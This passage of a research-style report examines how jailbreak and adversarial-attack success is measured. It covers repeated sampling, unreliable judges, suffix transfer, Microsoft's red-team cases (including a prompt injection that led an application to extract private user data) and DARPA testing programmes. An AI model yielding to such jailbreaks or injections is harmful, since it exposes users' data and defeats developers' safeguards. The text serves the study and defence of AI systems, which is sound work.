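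The 2.7% does not correct the GPT-4 result, because GPT-4 was far more capable than these models and probably understood the languages better. Nguyen and colleagues also did not check Qwen3-30B's verdicts against human labels, and a language model acting as a judge can miss successful jailbreaks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels on 596 answers. Three general chat models acting as judges found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. A dedicated classifier found 97%, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless.

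Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that Qwen3-30B helped run two of the attacks, including PAP, which ranked first when Qwen3-30B was the judge. They did not repeat the whole experiment and do not claim statistical significance. Chance could hardly explain a gap of 140 successes out of 150, but it might explain some of the smaller differences between attacks.

### Why more attempts raise the rate

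The formula for a car accepting a fake sign also applies to repeated attempts at a jailbreak. If each of K independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. A paper that counts a request as broken after any success can therefore report a 60% success rate for an attack that works on only 1% of attempts.

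The formula overestimates the overall success rate when requests differ in difficulty. If half the requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half can never succeed, the average chance is still 1%, but 90 attempts break only about 42% of the requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) explains that averaging over unequal requests makes the overall rate climb more slowly than the formula predicts.

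The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed the fictional-story attack one answer per request and a rewording attack up to 25. The rewording attack scored 64% and the story attack 32%. They then gave the story attack five answers and limited the rewording attack to a single search of at most five rounds. The story attack then scored 66% and the rewording attack 16%. The number of answers may not explain the whole reversal, because running fewer separate searches also changed which rewordings the attack explored.

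More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful one will still appear to fail on 87% of requests after 100 attempts each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that Best-of-N, which repeats a request many times with small random changes, had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

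### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. Doctors, for example, would not compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures what it is supposed to measure.

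Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 paper that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for GCG, the computed-suffix attack. The new attack sampled eight answers at each of 49 model settings and counted as a success if any of the 392 answers succeeded, while GCG got one answer. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much an attacker gains from repetition alone. They sent 160 unaltered requests, 50 times each, to Llama 2 7B at a setting that makes its answers highly random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model in an earlier study that used a different judge. Chouldechova's group therefore wants anyone who proposes a jailbreak to show that it works better than repeating the unaltered request.

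Chouldechova and colleagues point out a weakness in the 83% figure: many of the requests were not really harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Llama 2 7B had complied with 31% of the requests on the first attempt in the earlier study. Some of the answers counted as successes therefore did not need to be prevented. This failure of measurement validity also affects the published jailbreaks' success rates.

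The judge can make a measurement invalid even if it is equally accurate on both systems. The expected success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time. On system A, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. On system B, the figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, yet B looks clearly less safe.

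These conditions apply to comparisons and rankings, not to showing that a weakness exists.

### Reporting more than the best result

Most jailbreaks have settings, and researchers usually report the success rate of the one that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting the whole distribution of results. They add two measures to the best rate. The variant sensitivity measure, (best − mean) / best, is 0 if every setting works equally well and close to 1 if only one works. Union coverage is the share of requests for which at least one setting works.

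They tested PAIR with nine settings and a second attack, which teaches the model a letter-substitution code, with 36 settings.

| Attack and model | Best setting | Mean | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Code, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Code, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The code attack's best rate on Mistral-7B, 81%, was about five times the mean. It came from a setting that left all 26 letters unchanged, so the requests were not in code. No setting that changed any letters exceeded 28%. The 81% may therefore reflect Mistral-7B's weak refusals more than the code, a possibility that readers could not have noticed from the best rate alone. Testing the plain requests could settle the question.

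Different settings break different requests, so the best setting's success rate understates what an attacker can achieve by trying several. Maple and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that only the best rate matters, because attackers will use whatever works best. They are right, but the share of requests broken by at least one setting also benefits from extra attempts. Repeating the best setting equally often would show how much of the gain comes from variety.

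For some purposes, an attack has to work every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a measure that counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. An attack that works on 90% of attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but it would succeed in all ten only 35% of the time.

### Suffixes that did not transfer reliably

In 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced GCG, which uses a model's gradients to find a suffix that makes the model comply with a request. The paper reported that suffixes computed on open models also worked, to "a notable degree", on models whose internals the attackers could not see.

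Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, re-tested on 13 open models whether jailbreak suffixes transfer from one model to another. They computed three suffixes for each combination of source models that had worked before, and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers. To identify harmful answers, they used a trained classifier instead of the original keyword search.

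Transfer was inconsistent. The average gain was zero on three of the models, including Llama 2 7B. All three had been trained on human or AI preferences between answers. Suffixes computed on one size of Llama 2 did not work on the other, and even those computed directly on Llama 2 13B produced an average gain of only 4 percentage points. Models trained for safety only by imitating good answers were much easier to break, and on most of them a suffix also worked for new kinds of request.

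Meade and colleagues reproduced part of the original result, including transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Their results are strong evidence against the belief that such suffixes work on nearly any model. They are weaker evidence that the resistant models were safe, because the researchers limited each search to 24 hours and took one short answer per request. The researchers do not claim that no transferable suffix exists.

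### Models that change without notice

Meade and colleagues gave little weight to their own results on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, because OpenAI might already have patched the models and might be running hidden filters. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this as a general obstacle, since many important models are closed and their developers update them without announcing it. If an attack fails a year later, nobody outside the company can tell whether the original claim was exaggerated or the developer has fixed the weakness. Yong and colleagues, for example, told OpenAI about the translation attack before publishing it, which gave the company a chance to fix it.

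Souly and colleagues could check the Scots Gaelic example fairly because OpenAI still offered the same date-stamped version of GPT-4. Such a check is possible only while the developer keeps the old version available, and it may still miss changes to the filters around the model.

Rando and colleagues go further and argue that research on attacking and defending language models may not be making meaningful progress. They say the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate than those of image classifiers. They accept that newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks, but say the worst case has barely improved. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues on language-model defences support their argument. FAR.AI's report that two 2026 models withstood its attacks is some evidence against it.

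### When one attempt understates the risk

Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak. When they sent each request once, all three judges found that none succeeded. They then sent each request 100 times at their software's default randomness setting. The keyword search counted all 50 as successful, the classifier 80% and Qwen3-30B 50%. In an informal check by hand, one author put the figure at about 42%.

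Keyword matching clearly inflated the result, since it counted some incoherent answers as successes. But the true rate appears to have risen from about zero to around 40%, which a single-attempt test would have missed. If each request had a 0.7% chance of success per attempt, a test that tried all 50 requests once would find no jailbreaks 70% of the time. An attacker who tried any one of them 100 times would have an even chance of success.

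Testers can estimate this risk without making every attempt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes a method that fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to the success chances of different requests. The number of attempts to assume depends on the attacker. A company might notice an account that sends the same forbidden request 100 times, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can ask as often as they like.

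## Attacks and testing outside the laboratory

Eight US Marines tried to sneak up on a robot that was supposed to detect people, and all eight succeeded. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, the software came from Squad X, a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. For six days, the Marines walked around in front of the robot to give it training data. On the seventh, they had to touch the robot without being detected. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

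The story comes from one witness, Phil Root of DARPA, who told it to Scharre. Task & Purpose gives the rules, the number of Marines and some of the tricks, but not the detection model, the sensor or the date of the test. It also omits how the other three Marines got through and whether the robot would have detected someone who simply walked up to it that day. It mentions no repeat of the test. Other news reports add little. Futurism, for example, relied on excerpts from the book that a journalist had posted on Twitter.

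The failure is believable because the software was trained only on people walking. But eight attempts are too few to measure a success rate. Even if the attempts were independent, a system that detected such tricks 31% of the time would miss all eight about 5% of the time. Scharre also told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. The anecdote is reasonable evidence that one experimental system failed against simple tricks, but weak evidence about surveillance products.

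### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The Marines needed no knowledge of machine learning, and most real attackers may not use any either. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) use three case studies to argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority.

A security company gave researchers data from a working detector of phishing pages, fake websites that trick people into giving away passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined 100 of the evasive pages closely and found simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo, according to Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative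 AI Products*.

These pages are unusually good evidence because real criminals made them and a real product had trouble classifying them. However, the sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Pages it confidently classified as harmless would not have reached the experts, and a skilled attacker would aim for that result. The sample therefore shows that simple tricks are common among borderline pages, but not how many attackers got through with more advanced methods.

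Another case study describes Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response is delayed and draws on several layers, so a spammer gets little of the feedback that a black-box attack needs. This design makes such attacks harder, but spammers may still have tried them.

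In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, which leaves out the time people spend planning it.

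Apruzzese and colleagues found that published research also rarely reports costs. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. The researchers want threat models to include both, because an attacker will normally choose the cheapest method that works. On this view, a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge can still be worthwhile.

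Apruzzese and colleagues titled their paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, but they wrote in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Later papers have repeated the title's claim without adding much evidence. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites them for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions.

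Attackers may use automated searches without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who improves a file by random search, using only the detector's outputs.

### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover attacks that never become public, but only if people notice them and are willing to report them. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and one security analyst said the subject "looks futuristic".

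The interviewers also asked which kind of attack would harm each organisation most. Ten organisations chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and two chose adversarial examples. None chose physical adversarial examples, perhaps because they did not make products such as cars or drones. These answers measure worry and readiness, not how often attacks happen. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), which drew on this study, also reports what industry professionals said when asked about their concerns.

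Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners more directly about their experience. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems or workflows. The researchers then sorted these 24 people's descriptions of what had happened.

| What the reply described | Replies | Share of all 139 |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion (fooling a finished model) | 3 | 2.2% |
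| Poisoning | 2 | 1.4% |
| Data breach | 6 | 4.3% |
| Other security problem unrelated to machine learning | 4 | 2.9% |
| No usable detail | 9 | 6.5% |

Only five people (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of the three evasion cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. One of the poisoning cases needed no technical skill either. Workers hired to label training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

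The five replies probably leave out some attacks that participants had seen. One participant, answering a different question, described users who tested comments to learn what triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, then shared their findings. This is a manual black-box attack, but the five replies don't include it.

The 3.6% is not an estimate of how many companies suffer attacks. Grosse and colleagues recruited many participants from online communities, including one for users of a toolbox of attacks and defences. Nine people declined because they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant. Both the recruitment and these refusals could have raised the share of participants who reported an attack. Another person declined because of confidentiality, which may have lowered it.

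### Why incident records are incomplete

Public records of incidents are also incomplete. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. Their search does not cover attacks on the chatbots and agents that came into wide use later.

Other collections include attacks that no criminal carried out. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews alleged real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One of its categories covers attacks by academics, some on real products, where it is unclear who would have a motive to do the same. Another covers attacks that would not achieve a realistic attacker's goals. The tests on commercial cars, also carried out by researchers, prove that the products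 had weaknesses but not that anyone has exploited them.

Counts of known attacks can also misrepresent which methods attackers use, because some methods are easier to notice than others. Suppose criminals make 100 crude attacks and 20 computed ones on a company, which notices 90 of the crude attacks and one of the computed ones. It will record a ratio of 90 to 1, although the true ratio is 5 to 1. A successful evasion is especially easy to miss because it can look like an ordinary mistake by the model, as with the two self-driving cases in the survey.

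Companies may also keep quiet about the attacks they do notice, because a public report can worry customers and show other attackers what works. Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported for these reasons, but the vague answers that Grosse and colleagues received suggest that even an anonymous survey does not fully overcome this reluctance.

Attackers' use of simple tricks is also weak evidence about what else they could do. A criminal who can get a phishing page past the detector by stretching a logo has no reason to use a gradient attack. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* similarly attributes the rarity of more demanding attacks on language models to how little effort it takes to jailbreak most of them. Attackers may change their methods once the simple ones stop working, as spammers did when filters began reading text inside images.

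### Microsoft's tests of its own products

A company's red team knows about every attack it makes, so its records do not have the gaps that undetected attacks leave. Microsoft's team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products by October 2024. It reports that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better.

In one test, the team attacked a model that takes text and pictures. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but it often complied when the team wrote the instructions on top of a picture. In another test, the team attacked a whole application. The team first used prompts in a language with little training text to identify the application's internal functions. It then used a prompt injection to make the application write a script that called those functions, and finally ran the script to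 extract private user data. People wrote all the prompts by hand.

Some failures came from the software around a model. One AI service that processed videos used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, so an attacker could upload a malicious file that made the service access Microsoft's internal systems. Microsoft updated the program and cut it off from the network. A test that attacked only the model would have missed this weakness.

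The team also plays ordinary users, such as someone in distress who asks a chatbot for advice. It argues that harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when an attacker forces the model to produce it. Most research on attacks assumes a hostile user and so overlooks these cases.

The report is good evidence that simple attacks can break commercial products, because the team worked on so many of them. It is weaker evidence that simple attacks work better than complex ones, since it describes five chosen cases and gives no success rates for either kind. It also covers the work of Microsoft's testers rather than criminals. The team observes that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than computed suffixes, which fits the argument by Apruzzese and colleagues. But the attacks shared publicly may differ from those criminals keep private.

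### Military programmes: GARD and SABER

GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), one of two programmes DARPA has funded on attacks against AI, aimed to develop defences that work against broad categories of attack instead of one attack at a time. DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's public products, which include Armory, a platform for repeatable tests of defences, and APRICOT, a dataset for testing how well physical patches fool object detectors. Google contributed a set of sample defences for researchers to practise on.

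DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that by March 2024 DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office and was winding the programme down. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses", but the article gives no measurements. Turek also gave a hypothetical example of a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus.

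DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to test whole military systems in realistic conditions. DARPA writes in *SABER* that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. DARPA has a reason to stress this gap, since it justifies the programme, and secret demonstrations may exist. The statement is still notable because it comes after a decade of research on adversarial examples.

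*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two planned nine-month exercises. In one, a red team will try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle as it crosses difficult terrain. In the other, it will try to make a drone fail its mission. Both exercises therefore measure success at the level of the whole system. The team can combine physical objects, attacks on the AI, hacking and electronic warfare. It will have to deal with several sensors at once, and DARPA will vary how much the team knows about the target (DARPA, *SABER Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025).

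The programme scores the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal average speed. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team. The team's goal is to raise R to 20% above its starting level by the third of four experiments and 40% above it by the fourth.

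If an attack cuts the vehicle's speed from 20 km/h to 10, P is 0.5. With equal weights, and T and C also at 0.5, R is 2. If the team then halves the cost, C falls to 0.25 and R rises 20% to 2.4. The team would meet the target for the third experiment without slowing the vehicle any further. Scoring cheaper attacks higher makes sense if they are the most likely, but readers of any results will need the speeds as well as the score.

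The work is still under way. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems. In May 2026, Kitware (2026), a software company developing physical attacks for the programme, announced a two-year, $4 million contract. Bastian's plan includes classified work, so DARPA may never publish some of the results.
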